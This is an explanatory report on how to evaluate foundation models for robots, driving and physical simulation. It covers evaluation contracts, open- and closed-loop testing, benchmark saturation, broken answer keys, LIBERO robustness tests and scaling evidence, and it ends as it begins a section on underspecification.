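# Can evaluations of foundation models for physical systems stay meaningful as the models grow?

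## What is an evaluation contract for a physical system?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on large and varied data, then adapt to many tasks. The familiar ones write text, but others now deal with physical systems, meaning systems whose state changes in the material world, such as a vehicle, a power grid or the atmosphere. These models steer cars, move robot arms, forecast storms and simulate fluids.

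An evaluation contract for a foundation model of a physical system is a written statement, made before testing, of the claim that a result will support, the conditions the claim covers, the evidence it requires and the decision that follows. Engineers routinely work this way when they test a boiler, fixing the pressure, the duration and the consequence of a leak before the test begins. Machine-learning benchmarks typically fix only the tasks and the scoring, so readers have to fill in the rest themselves and may do so differently.

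Any such agreement becomes harder to maintain as models scale up. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. A developer who increases any of these has a new model, but often evaluates it with the old test.

### The models concerned

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Roboticists call the part of a system that turns observations into actions a policy, so a vision-language-action model is one kind of policy. Nomagic, which makes picking robots, runs one in live warehouses. The company claims that the model halved the human interventions its robots caused, according to *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026).

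Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes driving models as converting sensor data into steering and braking commands. One example is Alpamayo-R1, which *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites as an attempt to combine reasoning with action prediction for rare traffic situations. Forecasting models output predictions rather than actions. Microsoft's Aurora predicts the state of the atmosphere, and Amazon's Chronos forecasts future values of a series of measurements, such as the load on a power grid.

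A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to chosen actions. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six different research objects now called world models, from video generators to compact models that never output a picture. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is one of the compact models, and its developers tested it on tasks that included robot planning. A learned physics simulator is used in place of the numerical solvers that physicists run on their equations. Walrus, a model for fluids, draws on a 15-terabyte dataset covering 19 physical scenarios, according to the Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025).

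### A robot that picks parcels

A robot arm in a warehouse might lift parcels out of a container and put them on a conveyor belt. Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub* describes 45 humanoid robots doing similar work at a mail centre in Hangzhou. According to their developer, Robotera, each robot feeds more than 1,500 parcels an hour. Throughput doesn't measure how many parcels the robots drop.

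*Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) describes a smaller robot of the same kind in more detail. People steered the arm by remote control through about 600 grasps of soft packages, and a vision-language-action model learned to imitate these grasps from about 110,000 recorded frames.

The easiest way to test a policy like this is to set aside some of the recorded grasps, say 60, before training. After training, the tester shows the policy the images from those grasps and measures how far its proposed movements are from the human operator's. This measures held-out performance, which is performance on data that the developers kept out of training but drew from the same source. The camera, the container and the operators' habits are the same as in training.

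The conditions a model meets in use may differ from the data it learned from. This difference is called distribution shift. For example, a customer might switch to glossy packaging, or low sun might come through the loading door. Robots face more kinds of shift than text models do, because the robot's body is also one of the conditions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that one arm may be able to make a motion that another can't. The parcel experiment gives a small example of distribution shift. A version of its model with most of the language component removed succeeded in 55.0% and 66.7% of grasps in the two ordinary layouts, but in 40% when the researchers took the container away.

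The test on recorded grasps has another limitation, even when nothing shifts. It is an open-loop test, which means the policy's outputs never affect what happens next. Suppose the policy would close the gripper a centimetre too far left. On the recording, the error is one centimetre, and the next image shows the parcel safely in the human operator's grip. On the real robot, the parcel tips against the container wall. The next image shows a tilted parcel of a kind no operator recorded, the policy handles it worse, and the error grows. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it observes next. Open-loop scoring can also be too harsh, since the operator's recorded movement may be only one of several good ones, and a policy that makes a sound pick from the other side gets a lower score.

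How much this matters in practice depends on which policies are being compared. *WorldToken* (2026) plots open-loop error against closed-loop success for 50 policies on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. Lower error generally went with higher success, but error did not reliably rank neighbouring checkpoints, the successive saved versions of a model in training. Open-loop error, which is easy to measure, therefore helps to rule out bad policies but is a poor guide for choosing between two decent ones, which is the choice a warehouse would usually face. Comparisons between different designs have a further problem. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a study of four policy families on a low-cost arm, notes that prediction errors grow with distance into the future, so a policy that commits to a longer stretch of movement before its next observation can score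 worse for that reason alone.

Policies that look better in open loop sometimes do worse in closed loop. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports an open-loop measure of how well policies withstand errors in a robot's reading of its own position. Among diffusion policies (which produce a movement by refining random noise step by step), the ones that looked most robust succeeded least often in closed loop, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over 16 policies. This strong relationship made the measure useful for prediction. The researchers fitted a curve to the closed-loop results of some policies, registered their prediction rules, and trained new policies, whose success they could then predict without running them in closed loop. The result covers one family of policies on one task, but it suggests that an open-loop number can be good evidence once somebody has done the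 closed-loop runs needed to interpret it.

In an open-loop test, a world model predicts from a true recorded history. In a closed-loop test, a policy acts on scenes the model has generated, so the model has to stay coherent even as its earlier mistakes carry into later predictions. Yu and colleagues observe that many world models look strong in open-loop tests but degrade sharply in closed-loop tests.

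### Three published versions of the contract

Three proposals from 2026, from different areas of the field, try to link evaluation results to uses in advance. Each covers a different part of the problem.

*Post-AGI Physical World Foundation Models*, a workshop proposal for the machine-learning conference ICLR, sketches a model of industrial plant dynamics that engineers could transfer from one site to another. It calls for "evaluation contracts" that link the model's uncertainty to the choice between deploying and abstaining, with abstention required when the model cannot show an intervention to be safe. In this proposal, the contract is an operating rule applied to each of the model's recommendations.

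The decision contract of Yu and colleagues, from June, is a declaration that developers make before they benchmark a world model. In one sentence, they state the family of tasks, the class of policies the model will serve, the action interface (the form in which commands reach the robot), the horizon over which the model must predict, and the decision use. The idea draws on the value-equivalence principle, an older result in reinforcement learning. Under this principle, two models of an environment are equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they lead to the same updates of the estimated values. A model's accuracy can therefore be defined only for a particular use. For example, a model that blurs the address label on a parcel but gets the grip right is as good as a perfect model for picking, even though it is useless for sorting by postcode.

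The declared use determines which evidence counts. If the use is video prediction, picture quality is a fair target. If it is policy evaluation, the model has to rank candidate policies correctly. If it is policy optimization, where an algorithm searches for a better policy inside the model, testers also need to know whether the search leads to situations where the model overestimates how well a policy performs. Yu and colleagues give an example with hypothetical models of a pick-and-place task. One produces beautiful video but shows nearly the same smooth grasp whatever command the gripper receives. Another has visible flaws in its pictures but correctly predicts whether a given grip will touch the object and lift it. A score weighted towards video quality favours the first model, even though the second is better for choosing a policy.

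The paper anticipates the objection that this is close to a tautology, since a model for decisions obviously needs a test on decisions. It replies that the point is empirical. Two benchmarks that measured both video quality and usefulness, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, found that video quality did not reliably track usefulness, so the common practice of reporting it as evidence of usefulness can mislead. That seems right, though two benchmarks are limited evidence for a claim about a whole field, and the paper allows that video quality and usefulness may go together in some domains.

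In September, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the term "evaluation contract" to systems already in use in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, with automated driving as their case. Their contract sets out the assumptions under which operational records, such as crash reports, can count as evidence for a claim: what the records measure, how much use they cover, in which conditions, and how and under whose control they were collected. The evaluator starts from the claim and works back to the data. They point out that if the right information wasn't logged from the first day, later analysis may not be able to recover it.

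All three proposals reject a single score that is good for every purpose. They differ on what should follow a failed test, and only the ICLR proposal writes the consequence into the contract. Yu and colleagues' contract has no field for a pass mark. Their separate benchmark protocol offers sample thresholds, such as ordering at least 75% of policy pairs correctly, but they call the numbers illustrative and want each domain to register its own in advance. Lin and colleagues require a statement of who holds the data and who chose the comparison, which the world-model contract does not require. A full contract needs a declared use, an account of the evidence and a binding decision, each taken from a different proposal.

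These proposals have barely been tested. Lin and colleagues describe their contract as conceptual. The abstract of the ICLR proposal presents the scheme as falsifiable with logged plant data but reports no results. Yu and colleagues surveyed other people's evaluations without running their own protocol, and they concede that their strong recommendations are "partly aspirational" for real robots. The nearest thing to a test comes from the neighbouring field of AI solvers for the equations of physics. *When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?* (2026) froze 104 "claim contracts" before the final evaluation, including the scoring and the boundary between pass and fail, and kept the reference answers away from the process that issued the verdicts. This shows that people can write such contracts in advance and check them mechanically, at least where a reference answer exists, but there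 is none for a parcel that slid off a warehouse belt.

### The contract for the parcel robot

Suppose the warehouse has three candidate policies and does not want to stop the line to try each one. It has a world model that predicts what the cameras would show for a given arm movement. It plans to run the candidates inside the model and install whichever picks best. The left-hand column below lists the nine fields that Yu and colleagues recommend; the entries are invented.

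| Field | Entry for the parcel robot |
|---|---|
| Task family | Soft packages, one at a time, from a full wire-mesh container to a belt; one arm, two cameras; success means an undamaged parcel on the belt within 15 seconds |
| Policy class | Vision-language-action models that imitate human operators |
| Action interface | Short sequences of gripper positions and openings, sent directly to the controller |
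| Decision use | Policy evaluation: rank three candidates before installation |
| Task-relevant features | Parcel position, contact with the gripper, collisions with the container wall |
| Horizon | One full pick, from first image to release |
| Deployment regime | Mixed: ranking inside the model, checks on the real arm |
| Allowed supervision | Camera video, logged commands, operators' success labels |
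| Uncertainty interface | Disagreement among five separately trained copies of the model |

The contract is useful mostly because it limits the claims a result can support. A good result under this contract supports no claim about rigid boxes. It also gives the warehouse no grounds to train a fourth policy inside the world model, because a model that ranks three fixed policies correctly can still have errors that a training algorithm exploits. The entry on the action interface matters more than it may seem to, because it affects what is being evaluated. If the developers had inferred the robot's actions from video instead of logging the commands, a result would describe the whole chain of software, including the inference step, rather than the world model alone.

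Something similar is true of the policies. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how a team got a robot to tuck an accessory bag into the space left in a package. The work included changes to the hardware, the software, how the robot executed its movements and how the team collected data, so a success rate from that factory reflects the installation as much as the model.

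The warehouse manager would still have to add a pass mark, the number of real picks that will check the ranking, and a commitment to install the winner if the real arm confirms the ranking and keep the old policy otherwise. The table also has no field for model size or the amount of training data. If the developer delivers a successor with ten times the parameters, every entry in the table can stay the same. Whether the result still means the same thing then depends on the answers to three questions.

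- **Can the test still tell models apart?** In one layout of the parcel experiment in *Drop-Then-Recovery*, the full model succeeded in 63.3% of grasps, and a version without half of its language component in 65.0%. Each figure rests on 60 grasps, so the gap is a single parcel. The researchers conclude that much of the language component is redundant for this task. They may be right, but a test of this size would often look the same if the cut had cost several percentage points.
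- **Does the score still predict behaviour in use?** A curve that links open-loop error to real success, fitted on small policies, may not hold for large ones. A larger training set may also contain the very parcels that the tester thought were new.
- **Can anyone afford the evidence?** To confirm a true difference as small as 63.3% against 65.0%, the standard formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power) calls for about 13,000 grasps per model. In batches of 20, that is 650 batches. At the pace Robotera claims, a robot on a live line would handle as many parcels in under nine hours, so for dropped parcels the answer depends on whether the tester has access to a working line. For a failure as rare as an injured worker, nine hours on one line would tell the tester almost nothing.

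## Why do fixed benchmarks stop telling models apart as models grow?

A fixed benchmark is a test whose tasks, data and scoring stay the same from one model to the next. Developers like fixed benchmarks because they can compare new scores directly with old ones. But fixed benchmarks can saturate, which means the differences between the top scores are too small to tell the models apart. The parcel experiment was too small to separate its models from the start. Larger benchmarks usually begin with clear gaps and lose them, and general AI benchmarks can lose them fast. In a sample of 60 language-model tests, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 42.9% of those released in the previous two years had already saturated.

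### How the differences disappear

Models solve the easy items of a test first. Once every leading model solves an item, that item adds the same amount to every score and no longer helps to compare the models. If two robot policies try 100 tasks and both complete the same 95, only the other five can separate their scores. If one policy then completes three of those five and the other completes two, they score 98% and 97%, a difference of one task.

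*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a small formal model of this. A system's score equals its true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random error divided by B, the validity of the benchmark. B is a weighted sum over the items, and each item contributes φ(θ − c) × (1 − z). Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models, and z runs from 0 to 1 according to how predictable the item has become, for instance through appearing in training data. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals capability. The leading models all solve items far below that point and all fail items far above it, so these items contribute little to B. As c rises past the difficulty of a fixed set of items, B falls and the random error in each score grows.

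Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of φ, so their model shows what follows if items behave this way. The assumption seems mild, but it does not determine how fast the decline is, which depends on how many hard items the designers included.

Chance matters more as the gap between two policies narrows. Suppose each policy makes 500 attempts, and one succeeds in 98% of them (10 failures) and the other in 97% (15 failures). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would vary across repeated tests, is √(0.98 × 0.02/500 + 0.97 × 0.03/500), or about one percentage point. The observed gap of one point is well within the usual 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 points, so the test gives no good reason to prefer the first policy. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size would require about 3,800 attempts per policy.

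The noise in the scores shrinks as success rates approach 100%, but the gaps between models shrink faster. If two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of 500 attempts each, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, which is easy to detect. At 99% and 98%, the better policy still fails half as often as the other, but the gap is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Running more attempts reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct scoring mistakes. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 98%, and a model that has memorised the faulty key scores 100%. These errors hardly matter when the leading models are 20 points apart, but they can decide the order when the gap is one point. Instead of an answer key, robot benchmarks usually have a success checker, which is code that decides whether the object ended up in the right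 place. This code can also be wrong.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. They compute an index between 0 and 1 from a leaderboard in four steps.

1. Take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, as fractions.
2. Compute the standard error of their difference, SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m). This is the formula from the example above, except that m is the square root of the number of test items.
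3. Divide the score range by the standard error to get the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
4. Compute the index, exp(−R²).

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. To reach 0.7, the top five models' scores have to lie within about 0.6 standard errors of each other.

The square root in the second step is a judgement call. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the raw numbers would have made the largest tests look unsaturated almost automatically. But taking the square root makes 500 items count as about 22. If the best model scores 98% and the fifth 97% on 500 items, the index is 0.96 with the square root and 0.36, in the moderate band, without it. In their sensitivity check, the two settings ranked the benchmarks similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of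 the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

If the index counted every item, five equally good models would typically spread over about 1.6 standard errors by luck alone, giving an index of only 0.07. So some discount is reasonable, but the index is better for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

With that caution, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The sample came from developers' model reports and widely cited papers, and it included only text benchmarks, so none of them test robots. Among tests more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of recent ones. That trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the factors were fitted together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly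 because of the formula itself, in which more items mean a smaller standard error.

Some common precautions showed no benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended questions kept telling models apart no better than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks with private test data did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few for a firm conclusion. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age.

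The index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it also gives a high value when five models are bunched together at 40%, a limitation that matters for robots. Akhtar and colleagues call this pattern stagnation and concede that it is often hard to tell from saturation in practice. A later change in training methods may separate the models again.

### Ability, leaked answers and broken keys

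A saturated benchmark has served its purpose if the leading models score near the top because they can do the task. But scores can also converge there because of contamination, where the training data contained test items or close copies of them, so a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Developers can also train on the test task, using similar material but no actual test items, which can improve the score more than the wider skill.

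In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested for contamination by comparing models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems. MATH-500 was older than every model in the comparison, while AIME 2025 came from a competition in February 2025, so only models released later could have trained on its problems. They predicted each model's AIME score from its MATH-500 score and checked whether the later models beat the prediction. Among 90 models, the later ones did somewhat better than predicted, but not significantly (p = 0.15), so modest contamination could still be present. The check also has little power to detect training on the test task, because training a model on competition problems in general would probably raise both scores.

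Broken answer keys can make capable models look weak. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six sets of written physics questions on which leading models seemed to struggle. Of 308 apparent errors, the physicists traced 194 to a defective question or reference answer, 95 to the grading software, and 19 to the model itself. One question asked for the tension in a rope, and the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. Another asked for the energy of a magnetic system but didn't say which convention to use, and that choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

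Correcting these faults raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by experts, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. Most of the CritPt gain appeared before any questions were reworded, so it came mainly from corrections to the grading.

PHYBench, the set with the rope question, is a more troubling case for anyone who compares models. Before the correction, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. Afterwards they scored 89.9%, 87.6% and 90.2%. The spread shrank from 20 points to less than three, and GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last to first. Much of the original spread probably came from how each model wrote its formulas.

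The corrected scores also need some caution. For four of the six sets, including PHYBench, the reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted, and removing faulty questions from that pool may have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol a little. The scores before and after correction also cover different questions. For example, the reviewers kept 116 of the 202 from Humanity's Last Exam. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain gains of 30 to 60 points. A group of models stuck at half marks may have reached the highest score that a faulty answer key allows.

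### LIBERO, where the test tasks are the training tasks

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a bottle of salad dressing and placing it in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely adopted test of vision-language-action models. Its four main suites have ten tasks each, and the standard protocol runs 50 attempts per task, or 500 per suite. As in the example above, which also used 500 attempts, a one-point lead near the top means very little.

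The leading policies now have similar success rates. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies on the original tasks, with 200 attempts per policy. The best succeeded in 97.0% of attempts and the fifth-best in 94.0%. That gap is smaller than its 95% margin of error, which is about four points with so few attempts. The scores give a saturation index of 0.86 under the formula of Akhtar and colleagues.

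Zhou and colleagues argue that high scores on LIBERO don't show that robots have mastered its tasks, because the benchmark tests policies on the tasks they trained on. The instruction, objects, scene and criterion for success are the same in training and testing, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy can therefore score well by replaying movements it has memorised.

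To find out whether policies do this, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance or position, the wording of the instructions, the goals or the surroundings. They then tested three well-known policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Success rates that had exceeded 90% fell as low as 0.0%. The zeros occurred only with some changes, mainly moved objects and new goals, and even with those, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on one suite. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5, which Zhou and colleagues describe as larger and trained on more diverse data, did not fail completely until about 0.4.

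The individual failures look like memorisation. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm reached for the spot where the dressing usually was and grasped nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still carried out the usual task.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger version, with 10,030 tasks and seven kinds of perturbation: object layout, camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Changes to camera position and starting pose lowered performance the most. The policy UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% on the original tasks to 4.3% with a different camera view, and π0's fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

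Changes of wording did comparatively little harm because the policies made little use of the instructions. With the instruction left blank, the policy OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four suites. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in a familiar scene, success rates dropped nearly to zero.

The perturbations also separated policies that the original test could not. Six of the policies scored between 94.2% and 97.6% on LIBERO, but between 42.9% and 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Two of them were 0.1 points apart on LIBERO and 13 points apart on LIBERO-Plus.

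LIBERO-MOR, the latest of the three, covers more of the path from camera to motor. Its 22 perturbations affect the images, the instruction, the robot's reading of its own position, the commands sent to the arm, and the surroundings. With three strengths per perturbation, 40 tasks, and five random starting conditions per task, each policy makes 13,200 perturbed attempts, each paired with an unperturbed one.

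| Policy | Success on original tasks (%) | Success on perturbed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 |

Recent policies such as Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 lose more than a third of their success on perturbed tasks, though they don't collapse to zero overall. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA tie on the original tasks but differ by almost eight points on the perturbed ones. Averages also hide some complete failures. π0.5 kept 67% of its original success under mild motion blur but only 0.5% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at every strength. A buyer whose robot has a shaky camera might reasonably prefer TBD-VLA, even though π0.5 ranks higher in the table.

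That order depends partly on how Chen and colleagues composed the test. Every perturbation counts equally, and ten of the 22 affect the images, so the total favours policies with robust vision. The 13,200 attempts also provide less evidence than 13,200 independent attempts would, since they reuse the same 200 combinations of task and starting condition. Gaps of a point or so, like the one between TBD-VLA and CogACT, are probably too small to interpret.

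### Are the altered tests fair?

A developer whose policy fails these tests could object that they are unfair. The policy learned from demonstrations filmed from one camera position, and nothing in its training prepared it for another.

Whether the complaint is valid depends on what the developer wants the result to show. If the claim is that the policy can perform these 40 tasks under the training conditions, the original LIBERO is a fair test and the perturbations are irrelevant. If the claim is that the policy follows instructions or recognises objects, the original test is weak evidence, because a policy can pass it without doing either. Moving the bottle is then a fair change, because the bottle is visible in the image and named in the instruction, so the policy has enough information to choose the right movement.

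Some of the changes in LIBERO-MOR are harder to defend on these grounds. One makes the instruction ambiguous but keeps the original goal and success checker. A policy that reads the instruction carefully can't determine from it which goal the checker tests, but a policy that replays the usual task for the scene will pass. This change may therefore reward replaying, the habit that Zhou and colleagues set out to expose.

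Fei and colleagues tested how much of the failure comes from missing training data. They generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations under varied conditions and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Success under changed camera views rose to 92.8%, from 55.6% for a version trained on the original tasks. Success from changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The developer's complaint is therefore largely right about camera views, where the policy mostly lacked examples, but much less convincing about starting poses, where more data of this kind helped little.

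The experiment also suggests how LIBERO-Plus could saturate too. The new demonstrations came from the researchers' own automated pipeline for varying the tasks, so the 92.8% mostly measures performance on a kind of change the policy was trained on. Once other developers train on such data, high scores on LIBERO-Plus will mean less than they do now.

The contract for the parcel robot should specify which failures count before anyone runs a test. If the cameras are bolted to the frame, failures under a different camera view needn't count against a policy. Parcels land in a different place every time, so a policy that reaches for a memorised position is useless.

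### Is scale the cause?

Benchmarks can saturate even when models don't get bigger. In tests by Fei and colleagues on the original LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA scored 76.5% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1%. OpenVLA-OFT is the same underlying model with a different method of fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to particular tasks. It also uses an extra camera on the robot's wrist, but a version without that camera still scored 95.3%, so improved fine-tuning was enough to bring the model close to the maximum score.

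Zhang and colleagues collected the scores of about 7,000 language models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For a given size and date, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed, and treated this as the score a developer could attain. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period. Parameter count can't explain this rise, because it was held constant. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, the attainable score for the same size rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

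A recent small model may have trained on far more data than an old one, so Zhang and colleagues also related scores to the computation used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. On four of the six benchmarks, the relation they fitted to earlier models predicted the attainable scores of later ones well. On the mathematics problems, later models scored higher than the relation predicted for their pre-training computation. Better methods in the later stages of training are a likely reason, but the study used published scores, so it can't rule out that some developers trained on similar problems.

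Scale accounts for much of the progress on some benchmarks and less on others, but saturation makes its benefits hard to see. In the fitted model, size still had a larger effect on the mathematics problems than on MMLU-Pro at the end of the period (0.76 against 0.47). These effects are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A gain of one unit in log-odds raises a score of 52% to about 75%, but a score of 94% only to about 98%. When scores are already high, a larger model can therefore be considerably better than a small one and still score almost the same.

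All of these were language models, and robot policies may scale differently. But the OpenVLA comparison suggests that an evaluation contract for a robot should require checking whether the test still works even when the model hasn't grown. A new training recipe or set of demonstrations can also make a benchmark stop telling models apart.

### Information in the correct answers

Even when a benchmark is saturated, each attempt leaves a transcript, a full record of how the model reached its answer. Two models that both answer correctly may have reached their answers very differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from LASR Labs and several other institutions, tests whether evaluators can use transcripts to tell models apart when their scores no longer differ.

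The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as the reference for the next. An item counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The researchers kept only transcripts with correct answers to those items, so that the scores carried no information. They aimed to predict from these transcripts how capable each new model would be on the remaining, harder items. They measured capability with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates item difficulty and model ability together.

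The most successful approach had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which one showed more capability. On 16 new models, its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that didn't use transcripts. Three other approaches did not significantly beat the baseline. One used features such as transcript length, another used numerical summaries of the text, and the third graded each transcript separately.

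The factor of 5.3 somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, even though new models are usually better. A baseline that added the typical half-yearly improvement would have been harder to beat. By subject, the gain was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, not in mathematics or science.

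More seriously, the method failed on the reasoning models that developers introduced in early 2025, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. With models from late 2024 as the reference, the judges underestimated the new models' mathematical ability so badly that the method would have missed the clearest case in the data of an unusually capable new model. The squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models, against 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same months. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges roughly halved the error, but it was still far too large for the method to be useful.

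The same idea might suit robots. The log of a successful grasp can record how long the arm paused, how many times it retried and how hard it gripped, which a success rate leaves out. A warehouse choosing between two policies that both succeed 98% of the time could compare these measurements before paying for thousands more attempts. It would first have to check, using policies with different success rates, that those with more hesitant or clumsy successes also fail more often.

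## Does scale make held-out results a better guide to performance in use?

Developers scale models up partly because larger ones, trained on more data, usually score better on held-out data. They would like to conclude that these models also perform better in use. Held-out tests cost far less than road tests or trials on a working warehouse line, so developers often use them as a proxy for those trials. The evidence that scale makes held-out tests a better proxy is mixed, and most of it comes from simulators, which are also a proxy for real use.

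### Driving models that improved in both kinds of test

The most encouraging evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, to predict how road users will move. The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of human driving. Each model receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users over the past five seconds, the road layout and the traffic lights, but no camera images. It then predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The training loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the movements that followed.

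The models spanned seven compute budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest. At a fixed budget, a larger model trains on fewer examples, so each budget has a best model size. This size grew as C^0.63, where C is the training compute, and the best number of examples grew as C^0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples.

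At the best size, the loss L followed a power law in compute C, L = aC^b with b negative, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. If b were −0.3, for example, that factor would be about one half. The measured losses flattened out a little more than this formula predicts, and adding a constant, L = aC^b + L∞, gave a clearly better fit. The constant is a floor that more compute doesn't lower. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether it reflects how unpredictable people are in traffic or only the limits of the training data and inputs.

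They then briefly trained each model further to plan one car's path along a set route, and tested it in 30-second simulated driving scenarios. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 paths, and the software picked one for the car to follow. It chose a path close to the average of the others, with an adjustable preference for making progress. Some of the other road users followed recorded movements, while others could react. The number of failed scenarios fell as pre-training compute increased, following the same kind of curve as the loss. For this family of models, better open-loop results went with better closed-loop driving.

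However, some of this agreement follows from how the researchers defined failure. A scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The two progress conditions penalise differences from human driving, and so does the training loss. Collisions alone might fall at a different rate. The researchers also used closed-loop runs to tune each model's preference for progress separately, so that all the models drove about equally assertively. A developer with only open-loop results could not have done this.

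Another limit is the range of compute, which Baniodeh and colleagues caution is too narrow to establish a power law for the driving measures. Suppose a simulator records 200 failures at one compute budget and 125 at a budget a hundred times larger. A plain power law through both points predicts 78 failures after another hundredfold increase. A power law with a floor of 100 failures also fits both points but predicts 106. Between the two measured budgets, the curves differ by at most about eight failures, so noisy data could easily fit both.

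### Familiar and shifted conditions

The Waymo study compares open-loop with closed-loop results, but it doesn't test the models in unfamiliar conditions, such as a new city. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image classifiers on familiar test images and on images from shifted conditions, such as wildlife photographs from new camera sites. Classifiers that did better on the familiar images generally did better on the shifted ones too, across different architectures and amounts of training data.

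The relation was close to a straight line once the researchers converted each accuracy with the probit function, which expresses a percentage as a position on a bell curve. On this scale, 84% becomes 1.0 and 98% becomes about 2.0. If a shift lowers every classifier's score by 0.5, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 69% and the second's to 93%, so the better classifier stays ahead and loses fewer percentage points.

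The robot results from *LIBERO-MOR* show a similar pattern. Across its seven policies, the rank correlation between success on the original tasks and success on the perturbed tasks is 0.88 (1 would mean identical orders). Policies changed order only when their original scores were within a point of each other.

The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues themselves found weak correlations for some shifts, including one between hospitals in tissue images. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) reported real datasets on which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data moved in opposite directions. They argued that earlier studies had missed such cases because of the models those studies compared. Evaluators should therefore check the correlation for each kind of shift.

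### Underspecification

Held-out scores can be a poor guide to performance in use even when the test is large and scored correctly. One reason is that training can be underspecified, meaning that it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere (D'Amour et al., 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*).

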